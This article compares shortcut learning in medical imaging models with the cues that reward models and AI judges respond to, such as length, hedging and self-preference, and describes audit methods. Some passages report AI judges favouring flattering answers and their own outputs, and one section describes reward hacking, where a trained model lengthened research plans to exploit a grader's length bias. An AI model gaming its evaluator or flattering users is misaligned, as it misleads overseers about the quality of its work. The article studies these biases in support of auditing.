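# Auditing AI evaluators of expert work with the tests that exposed confounded medical imaging models

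## How imaging models learn the wrong cue, and what an AI evaluator does

Medical imaging models are neural networks that take in a scan and output the probability of a disease. Some have scored well in tests by responding to traces of the hospital, the scanner or the treatment instead of signs of the disease. This is called shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the faces of the people asking. Researchers exposed these models by removing the evidence from the scan, testing on scans from new hospitals, splitting the results by subgroup, mapping which pixels affected the output and editing one feature at a time.

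An AI evaluator is any model that scores or ranks work. Developers and researchers now use such models to grade medical answers, research plans and scientific papers, because expert grading is slow and expensive. Like a confounded imaging model, an evaluator can agree with experts on most test cases while responding to the wrong cues, such as length, confidence or polish. Whether the imaging tests would reveal this depends on how alike the two kinds of model are in how they learn and what their scores measure.

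### How a hospital tag comes to predict pneumonia

To build an imaging classifier, researchers label a collection of scans, for example as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The network takes a scan's pixels and outputs a probability. A training program compares that probability with the label, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the training scans. The researchers then test the network on scans they held back. No one specifies what pneumonia looks like or where it appears in the scan, so any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label will help reduce the error.

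Suppose hospital A treats many severely ill patients, and a third of its chest radiographs show pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred at hospital B. Technicians at the two hospitals place different metal tags in the corner of the picture. If researchers train a network on both collections, it can do well by recognising the tag. It gives every radiograph from A a high probability of pneumonia and every radiograph from B a low one, without using the lungs.

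This is close to a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Technicians marked left and right with metal tokens, which often differed between sites. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs.

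These patterns come from ordinary care. Most Mount Sinai radiographs came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the marks of a portable scanner are associated with severe illness. Portable scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards showed pneumonia in 41.1% of cases, against 32.8% in its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and a network identified which department an image came from without error. Treatment also leaves marks, such as the chest drain that often accompanies a collapsed lung. Labelling contributed too, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted a diagnosis as positive even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. The NIH labels followed a stricter rule.

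A *cue* is a feature of the input that predicts the label but is not what the model should judge, such as the hospital tag. A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a cue instead of the intended evidence. A *confounder* is a variable that creates a cue because it is linked to both the input and the label. Here the confounder is the hospital, which determines the tag in the image and, through its mix of patients, the rate of pneumonia. The tag is a cue even if the network does not use it, so finding a cue in the data does not prove that the network takes a shortcut.

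*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates cues that exist in the world at large from cues created by the way someone collected the data. Most hospitals use portable scanners for sicker patients, so that cue exists outside the dataset, whereas the tag predicts pneumonia only because researchers pooled two particular collections. The survey also gives several reasons why networks learn such cues even when real evidence is available. The training objective rewards a correct label however the network arrives at it. Training also tends to settle on the simpler pattern, and the cue may be less noisy than the evidence. A tag looks much the same every time, while early pneumonia can be a faint shadow.

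### AUC on six patients

The usual measure of how well a classifier separates sick from healthy patients is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On a small set, we can compute it by pairing every sick patient with every healthy one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the sick patient scores higher, counting a tie as half. The table gives invented scores for three sick and three healthy patients, from one model that uses the lungs and another that uses only the tag.

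| Patient | Hospital | Condition | Score from the lungs | Score from the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | sick | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 2 | A | sick | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 3 | B | sick | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4 | A | healthy | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 5 | B | healthy | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 6 | B | healthy | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Three sick and three healthy patients make nine pairs. The lung model gets eight of them right and fails only on patient 3 against patient 4, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The tag model gets four pairs right, ties on four and gets one wrong. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the tag model's AUC is exactly 0.5, so the 0.67 is not evidence of diagnostic skill.

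The effect is larger in real data. When Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test radiographs only by each hospital's average pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861. Their trained network reached 0.931 on the pooled set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai radiographs and 0.733 on the NIH radiographs when each was tested separately. In many of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

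The researchers also tested whether the gap in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew new cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC on held-out patients from them was 0.739. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899, but the gain disappeared on radiographs from the third hospital system.

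Later work has identified more cues. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows. Some cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points to networks that predict a patient's race from images in which human experts see no sign of it. The problem also arises in newer kinds of test. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of medical questions about images, screens out cases in which a tube, an implant or other treatment material reveals the answer.

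*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a scoping review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, concludes that most current machine-learning studies in the field neither report nor test for shortcut learning. The reviewers examined 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. Because those 37 papers are themselves about detecting or mitigating shortcuts, they can't be used to estimate how many studies in the field omit such tests. The conclusion reflects the reviewers' judgement of the wider literature.

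### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is a model trained on preferences or scores to output a number for the quality of an answer, and developers often use that number to train another model. It learns much as an imaging classifier does, with answers in place of scans. The training data typically consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with a mark on the one that a person preferred. The default way to turn such choices into scores, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

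P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people preferred receive high probabilities, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability, so a single score has no absolute meaning. The formula also assumes that one number can capture quality and that it does not matter who compared the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says both assumptions are often violated in practice.

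The natural check on a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better answer higher on pairs not used in training. Like AUC, pairwise accuracy measures the share of pairs ordered correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. But AUC compares each sick patient with every healthy one, including those from other hospitals, while pairwise accuracy compares only answers to the same question. Anything that belongs to the question, such as its topic or difficulty, is therefore the same for both answers and cannot by itself raise pairwise accuracy, though length, tone and patterns typical of the model that wrote the answer still can.

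They can also lower it. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), two clinicians compared answers about hospital patients from GPT-5 and from a small medical model called CLR-voyance-8B. On spine cases, they jointly preferred the small model in 85.6% of the decided comparisons. All but one of the off-the-shelf evaluators agreed with those verdicts less than 15% of the time, and the exception, MedGemma-27B, agreed 40.9% of the time. A rule that always chose GPT-5's answer would have agreed 14.4% of the time. On obesity cases, where the clinicians rated the two systems about equally, the evaluators agreed with them 72% to 80% of the time. The evaluators may be responding to something typical of GPT-5's answers, but the results would look the same if they really disagreed with the clinicians about what spine patients need.

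An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer, with or without a rubric. It may score one answer, compare two, or check an answer against a reference text. It doesn't need preference data of its own. Its sensitivity to cues comes from the underlying model's general training, which an auditor usually cannot inspect.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, gives a complete example, built to grade answers about what the medical evidence says on a treatment. An answer can earn up to 12 points: 3 for the right direction of effect, 2 for its size, 2 for the certainty of the evidence and 2 for citing at least two relevant sources, with single points for cautious wording, a reason for doubt and a report of harms. Penalties include 3 points for overclaiming and 6 for an invented source. The score is

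score = max(0, points earned − penalty points) / positive points available

An answer that meets the first four criteria and misses the three one-point criteria earns 9 of 12, or 0.75. If it also presents the effect as proven, the score falls to 6 of 12, or 0.50. If it also invents a source, the score is 0. Gumus uses a program to check for invented sources by comparing the citations with the search log, so at least that verdict does not depend on how the judge responds to the prose.

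Rubrics do not always constrain a judge so tightly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a weighted sum of separate verdicts with a method in which the judge receives all the criteria and returns one overall mark from 1 to 10. A cue can influence the overall mark more easily, since no explicit arithmetic ties that mark to the criteria. Even so, training on the overall marks produced stronger models.

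Both kinds of evaluator are in wide use. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies with AI judges in medicine. Of these, 54 were in clinical decision support, and most of the rest involved clinical notes, medical questions and communication with patients. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, an AI judge grades responses against 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies HealthBench's judge and grading instructions to 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results.

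In science, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one clearly identified AI review. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses language models to compare research proposals in pairs, then ranks the proposals with the Bradley-Terry model. But the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 forbade its reviewers to delegate judgement of a paper to a language model, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers inflated scores and failed to tell strong papers from weak ones.

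### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

| Imaging model | AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Disease | Quality of the work |
| Scan | Answer |
| Hospital | Model or author that wrote the answer |
| Scanner trace | Style |

The third and fourth rows matter most. A stronger model writes better answers on average and also has its own habits of length, layout and tone. Its style therefore predicts quality just as a hospital's tag predicts pneumonia, and an evaluator can score well by responding to the style. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) collects evidence that reward models favour long, confident answers and can weigh style above content. In the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors and mistook clear organisation for completeness.

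The first limit of the comparison with imaging models is that an AI evaluator's labels are harder to check. Radiologists disagree too, but a biopsy or the later course of the illness can often settle whether a patient had the disease. The quality of an answer often can't be checked against anything beyond the experts' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 grading decisions, mostly over borderline answers. Replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would barely help, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An auditor can therefore remove some disagreement by writing fuller test cases, but most would remain,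 because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Experts disagree with one another, which limits what a grader's agreement with them can show. On a subset of HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports agreement of 0.667 to 0.674 between AI graders and physicians and 0.728 among physicians, on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. A grader that scores well below 1.0 may therefore be near the ceiling. Agreement also depends on how the expert reference is defined. Li and colleagues describe one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

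In science, the experts' verdicts may be partly the work of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had reviewed for ICML 2026. Of the respondents whom the conference had barred from using language models, 22.5% admitted to using one. An auditor who uses such reviews as the reference may partly be comparing one AI evaluator with another.

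The comparison with imaging models is also weaker when an evaluator is used for training. A classifier's output does not change the patient's lungs, but when developers train a model on an evaluator's scores, the model's answers change to raise those scores. The model may exploit flaws in the evaluator instead of doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, including medical ones, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The plans grew much longer in early experiments. The team attributed this to longer plans being more likely to cover more rubric items and to the known bias of AI judges towards length, and strictly limited the length of the final plan.

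## Step one: listing the cues the evaluator could be using

An audit starts with a written list of suspected cues, because most of the later tests work only on cues the auditor has named. The auditor has to choose a variable before splitting the results by subgroup, and a feature before editing an answer. Zech and colleagues could measure how much information about the hospital improved their pneumonia network's performance because they knew which hospital had taken each radiograph. Writing the list before seeing any results also stops an auditor from trying dozens of features and reporting only the one that happened to stand out.

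Each item in the test set then needs a record of the model or person that wrote it, its length and formatting, its field, the rater and the date. A script can measure length and formatting afterwards, but nobody can reliably work out who wrote or rated the item. The field matters because an evaluator can fail in one specialty and do well in another, as the evaluators in *CLR-voyance* did on spine and obesity cases. The date matters because companies update their models, so two answers or verdicts under one product name may come from different versions.

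Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, kept most of this information. For each of 3,800 questions, they stored the reference answer, five models' names and answers, the physicians' ratings of correctness and difficulty, and the consensus verdict. They also logged when each AI judge finished its run. They warn that the biases they measured may change as providers update their systems.

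### How cues enter the data

Some cues, like the hospital tag, come from how people collected the examples. The same can happen in graded work when one source, such as a single strong model, supplies most of the good examples. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) suspect that this is why reward models respond to the style of particular language models, since public preference datasets include many responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They did not trace the effect back to the training data.

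Other cues are traces of an earlier verdict. A chest drain appears on a radiograph because a doctor has already diagnosed a collapsed lung. Graded work could carry similar traces if experts reviewed it before it entered the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains the published versions of accepted papers and the submitted versions of rejected ones. Only the accepted papers would include material added after review, such as thanks to reviewers and an extra paragraph on limitations, and an evaluator could use it to separate the groups. This parallel is an inference from the imaging case and not a documented finding. An auditor can guard against such traces by recording which version of each item is in the dataset and using only versions from before review.

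The raters' own tastes are another source of cues. A person comparing two answers may choose one because they like bullet points, and that preference then shapes the label itself. Scanner marks offer no close parallel, because a metal tag on an X-ray does not lead a radiologist to diagnose pneumonia. Collecting answers from new sources would not remove the bullet-point cue if the new raters shared the taste.

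*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These figures do not separate taste from quality, since the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

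A reward model can also have preferences that did not come from its preference data. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used the models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The study tested one-word answers about values, so the size of the effect on a medical answer is unknown, but the result is still a reason to record the evaluator's base model.

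### Cues measured in reward models

Many cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) counted five in RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models. For each cue, the paper split the pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of it than the other answer. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models on the two groups, with the "more" group first. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

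| Cue | Count | GRM (2B) | FsfairX (7B) | INF (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters in the answer | 89.9% / 89.3% | 95.1% / 77.9% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
| Paragraphs | Paragraph breaks | 92.8% / 90.7% | 93.2% / 75.6% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Word overlap | Share of the answer's words that also occur in the question | 92.2% / 89.9% | 79.5% / 82.5% | 97.4% / 95.7% |
| Exclamation marks | Number of marks | 94.3% / 85.6% | 90.8% / 71.1% | 97.9% / 90.7% |
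| Bold text | Bold markers | 94.0% / 100% | 94.0% / 66.7% | 98.0% / 66.7% |

The two groups contain different pairs, so a gap may only mean that one group is harder. That is unlikely for length, because GRM and INF did well on the pairs where the better answer was shorter. FsfairX's drop to 77.9% on those pairs therefore suggests a preference for long answers. The result for exclamation marks is less clear, because all three models lost between 7 and 20 points on the same pairs. The bold-text figures of 66.7% and 100% come from a group of only three pairs, so they support no conclusion. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since the smallest model had almost no length gap.

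Fein and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison using school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect solution with a correct one, then had a language model write a longer version of the correct solution. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. A reward model unaffected by length would pick the correct solution equally often whether it was concise or verbose.

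The same study tested two other cues, hedging and agreement with the user. To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. To test agreement, they had the user suggest a wrong answer in the question, and kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Picks concise correct solution | Picks verbose correct solution | Points lost to hedging | Sides with a wrong user |
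|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

Only the older DeBERTa model showed the well-known preference for long answers. It scored at chance on the concise solutions, so its 83.7% result came from length. The four newer models penalised length, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the old preference. An auditor should therefore list length as a cue that may raise or lower scores.

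Hedging and agreement with the user remain problems in strong open reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time of the study, yet it lost 27.1 points when the correct answer was hedged. Careful medical answers often have to express doubt, and the rubric in *EvidenceAgentBench* even awards a point for cautious wording. Agreement with the user matters in medicine when a patient's question contains a mistaken diagnosis.

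Answer position is a cue when the question lists several options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. On the mathematics questions, it was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was 15.0 for DeBERTa and at most 5.3 for the rest. A strong reward model can therefore look nearly free of the bias in one field and show it clearly in another. For an AI judge that compares two answers, the position cue is which answer comes first in the prompt.

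Resemblance to a particular model's style is harder to quantify. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text in its own style tends to receive a higher one. For each answer and language model m, Fein and colleagues computed

s(m) = log-probability of the answer under m / number of bytes in the answer

style score = s(m) − median of s over the other language models

Suppose an answer of 1,000 bytes has a log-probability of −600 under m, so s(m) is −0.60. If the median for the other models is −0.70, the style score is +0.10, and the answer is more typical of m than of the others. Subtracting the median reduces the effect of text that all the models assign high probability, such as common phrases.

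They did this for ten language models and 4,800 answers, then measured the rank correlation between the style score and the reward. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average size was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but some styles had stronger correlations. Answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tended to get higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. At the highest correlation, that style was associated with about 14% of the variation in reward ranks (0.37 squared). The study did not hold quality fixed, so some of the correlation may be deserved, since answers that resemble a good model's may be better.

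### When a cue is partly legitimate

Length raises the same difficulty. A complete answer about chest pain has to include the warning signs and when to call an ambulance, which makes it longer, so a good evaluator will often score longer answers higher. An evaluator's scores can rise with length because it rewards completeness, because it favors length itself, or both.

One standard is to hold the substance of an answer fixed. In the mathematics test, the extra words did not make the solution more correct, so they should not have made a wrong solution win. This standard works when someone can verify correctness, but extra words in a medical answer may add useful content.

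Bharadwaj and colleagues used human preferences as the standard instead. They rewrote answers to increase one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and compared how often evaluators and people preferred the altered version. If people choose it 40% of the time and the evaluator 60%, the excess is 20 points, measured from people's 40% rather than from an even split.

Reward models chose answers with list formatting about as often as people did and disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The vagueness questions were mostly about language-processing research, so that result is close to the grading of scientific work. Averaged over five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. However, the raters for jargon, length, lists and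 flattery were online workers. A specialist may want the technical term that a lay reader dislikes, so clinicians need to set the human baseline in an audit of a medical evaluator.

Auditors should also measure length effects among answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions. Across the five reward models, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when all the answers were pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same instruction. Much of the pooled correlation therefore came from differences between instructions.

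### Cues reported for AI judges in healthcare

Besides favouring fluent text, AI judges in medicine may prefer the first answer in a pair, longer responses and outputs from related models, according to Li and colleagues. The usual precautions are to randomise the order, hide the source model's name, control length, and repeat or combine verdicts. Hiding the name leaves the model's style visible, so an auditor should still record which model wrote each answer and compare scores by model.

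Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how three AI judges and people chose between answers to general questions in which the user stated an opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Philipp and colleagues tested AI judges of medical answers for favouritism. Five language models filled in a missing term in each German clinical question, and nine AI judges, including those five, marked the answers. The researchers compared each judge's marks for its own answers with the average marks that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models gave their own answers higher marks, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B marked its own 4.4 points lower. Judges also favoured answers from a related model in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. These judges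 included Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed best with the physicians.

This measure does not subtract a judge's general leniency, so a judge that is lenient towards everyone will appear to favour itself. It also compares each judge with other AI judges rather than with the physicians, so a judge that correctly accepts an answer the others wrongly reject will appear biased. Style is unlikely to explain the apparent favouritism, since the answers were single words or short terms. More plausibly, whatever led a model to write the wrong term would also lead it to accept that term when grading, and disguising the style would not prevent this.

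Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, corrected for leniency. Their measure starts from the criteria that an answer fails and takes the share that the judge wrongly marks as met:

self-preference ratio = share wrongly marked as met in the judge's own answers / average share in answers from unrelated models

A lenient judge has a high share in both places, so its ratio stays near 1. The researchers calculated this ratio for 12 judges on HealthBench, using the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, the two Llama judges had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, and the two Claude judges were slightly below 1.

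GPT-5 gave its own answers final scores about 4.6 points out of 100 above the reference scores, after correction for its average leniency, which could change the order of two close competitors. The small Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points, but six other judges, four of them from the Llama and Qwen families, also overrated them by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference can explain only part of the excess. Criteria that deduct points or concern communication or emergency referrals were especially prone to self-preference, while criteria about following instructions were less so.

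The HealthBench reference is a vote of AI judges, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the majority. Pombal and colleagues therefore also used programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5's verdicts on these were 97% correct, but its self-preference ratio was 20. When the researchers compared only code of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups and 0 in the easiest. GPT-5 could be highly accurate and still favour itself because a disproportionate share of its few errors came when it judged its own work.

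The judge that gave its own medical answers a large bonus was thus a small model, but the smaller bonus also appears in a model that was among the strongest of its time. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models in this study, so an auditor of a current judge should test for self-preference without assuming its size or direction.

### A readable cue may go unused

Software can suggest cues that nobody thought to list. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches a dataset for simple features that predict the label. On RewardBench2, it found the length and formatting cues without being told to look for them. In the benchmark's Focus section, length and formatting were associated with rejected answers, so an evaluator that favors long, formatted answers would do badly there. In the section that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate features passed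 the program's checks. The data there may contain no surface cue, or they may contain one that the program could not express.

The search ran on the data without an evaluator, so it shows only which shortcuts are available. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also examines a reward model's behavior. It proposes reasons for the model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and keeps only those that pass a check with edited answers. On a 7B model, this produced six candidates, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Numerical uncertainty belongs on the list separately from verbal hedging, which lowers scores.

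A cue may have little effect on an evaluator's verdicts even when it is clearly present inside the evaluator. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate verbose from concise solutions using only a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The AUC was 1.00 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.996 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, so the classifier could distinguish the two almost perfectly in both models. Yet the verbose version lowered the first model's accuracy by 12 points and the second's by 25.

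The list should record whether each cue predicts the experts' verdicts in this dataset, whether the evaluator's activations encode it, and whether altering it changes the evaluator's score. Only a change in the score shows that the evaluator uses the cue.

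## Step two: removing the evidence and seeing what score remains

Suppose an auditor blacks out the lungs in every chest radiograph and a model can still identify many of the patients with pneumonia. The main evidence of the disease is gone, so something else in the picture must predict the label. Removing the evidence can therefore expose cues that nobody put on the list, because the auditor only needs to know where the legitimate evidence is.

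An auditor can run the finished model on the damaged inputs, which shows how that model responds, but these inputs are unlike any it was built for. Alternatively, the auditor can train a new model on the damaged inputs and measure how well it predicts the label. A high score shows that the damaged inputs still contain a cue to the label, though the original model may not use it.

### Mammograms without the breast

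In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues trained networks to find cancer in mammograms from an American hospital and a British screening collection. Many of the images carry view markers, printed labels that give the side of the body and the angle of the X-ray. They also trained a model on images with all the breast tissue removed and only the markers left. Its AUC on the American data was 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736).

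The main cue was the absence of a marker. In the American training data, the cancer rate was 2.6% among images without markers and 1.2% among images with them. In the British data, the rates were proportionally closer and images with markers had the higher rate, at 20.4% compared with 17.7% for those without. The AUC there was only 0.542. Based on the paper's counts, sorting the American test images only by whether they had a marker would give an AUC of about 0.59. The model probably gained the rest of its American score from the markers' appearance or from combining the images in each exam.

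Tsue and colleagues erased everything outside the breast before training their later models, although a model that also saw the breast might have used the markers less. A network could still tell American from British images with an AUC of 0.954, so some cues remained.

### Shuffled pixels and the formula

Blanking out the evidence requires someone to locate it first. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues devised a method that doesn't need this step in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024). They applied it to 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, covering chest radiographs, CT scans, heart tracings (ECGs), recordings of lung sounds and written discharge summaries.

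The method shuffles the pixels of each image at random, in a new order each time the image is used in training. This destroys every shape, so no expert can read the result. But the number of pixels at each brightness level stays the same, so the image keeps its overall brightness and contrast, which vary with the scanner and its settings. The researchers trained a fresh model on the shuffled images and tested it on held-out shuffled images. If only shapes predicted the label, the model's AUC would be 0.5.

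They then used the result to predict how the normal model would do at another hospital:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The internal AUC is the normal model's score on held-out patients from its own source. The shuffled AUC minus 0.5 measures how much better than chance a model can do without any shapes. The formula subtracts this amount, on the assumption that such skill is worthless on patients from other sources.

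For MIMIC-CXR, a collection of radiographs from a Boston hospital, the internal AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.63. The formula gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, but the paper reports 0.73 because its calculation used unrounded AUCs. The normal model's AUC on radiographs from Stanford was also 0.73. The table shows this case and five others.

| Training data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Observed external AUC |
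|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest radiographs | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford chest radiographs | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 radiographs | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate was closer than the internal AUC in eight of the team's eleven comparisons. The Stanford model was an exception because it relied on few shortcuts, but the formula penalised it anyway.

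### Why the estimate failed on ECGs

The formula gave the ECG model an estimate of 0.52, which would make it almost worthless, but the model reached 0.70 on outside patients. It had to recognise electrical conduction faults and hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages. Shuffling scrambles the timing of an ECG but keeps every voltage, so the shuffled tracings probably still contained real evidence of disease.

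Ong Ly and colleagues also tested each shuffled model on shuffled data from the outside source. The ECG model kept an AUC of 0.60, while all the others fell to between 0.45 and 0.53. So 0.10 of the 0.38 that the formula subtracted carried over to new patients. Subtracting only the other 0.28 would give an estimate of 0.62, which is still low, although the outside set had only 157 patients and the confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 0.79. The formula also assumes that a model uses the cues as heavily when it has real evidence as when it has none, and the normal model may have relied partly on the shape of the heartbeat, which shuffling removed.

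The estimate can also be too high. Shuffling destroys any cue that consists of a shape and leaves the brightness counts unchanged, so the shuffled model can't find it. A poorly trained shuffled model also raises the estimate, because its low AUC makes the data look clean. Ong Ly and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a strict lower limit on external performance. They suggest more specific ways to destroy the evidence when auditors know the task well, such as masking the lungs to test a pneumonia model.

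### Predicting a judge's verdict from the rubric alone

When an AI judge grades with a rubric, the evidence is the answer being graded. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judge's verdicts could be predicted without that evidence. Four small language models responded to the conversations in HealthBench, and an AI judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each rubric criterion as met or unmet. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the wording of the criterion, without access to the conversation or the answer.

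The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones, so a classifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because one verdict was far more common than the other. For the Gemma model's answers, always guessing the more common verdict was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the classifier.

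The classifier also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of research queries with criteria for each query. Even a model that only counted the words in a criterion beat the constant guess on HealthBench. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet, and those criteria were longer on average.

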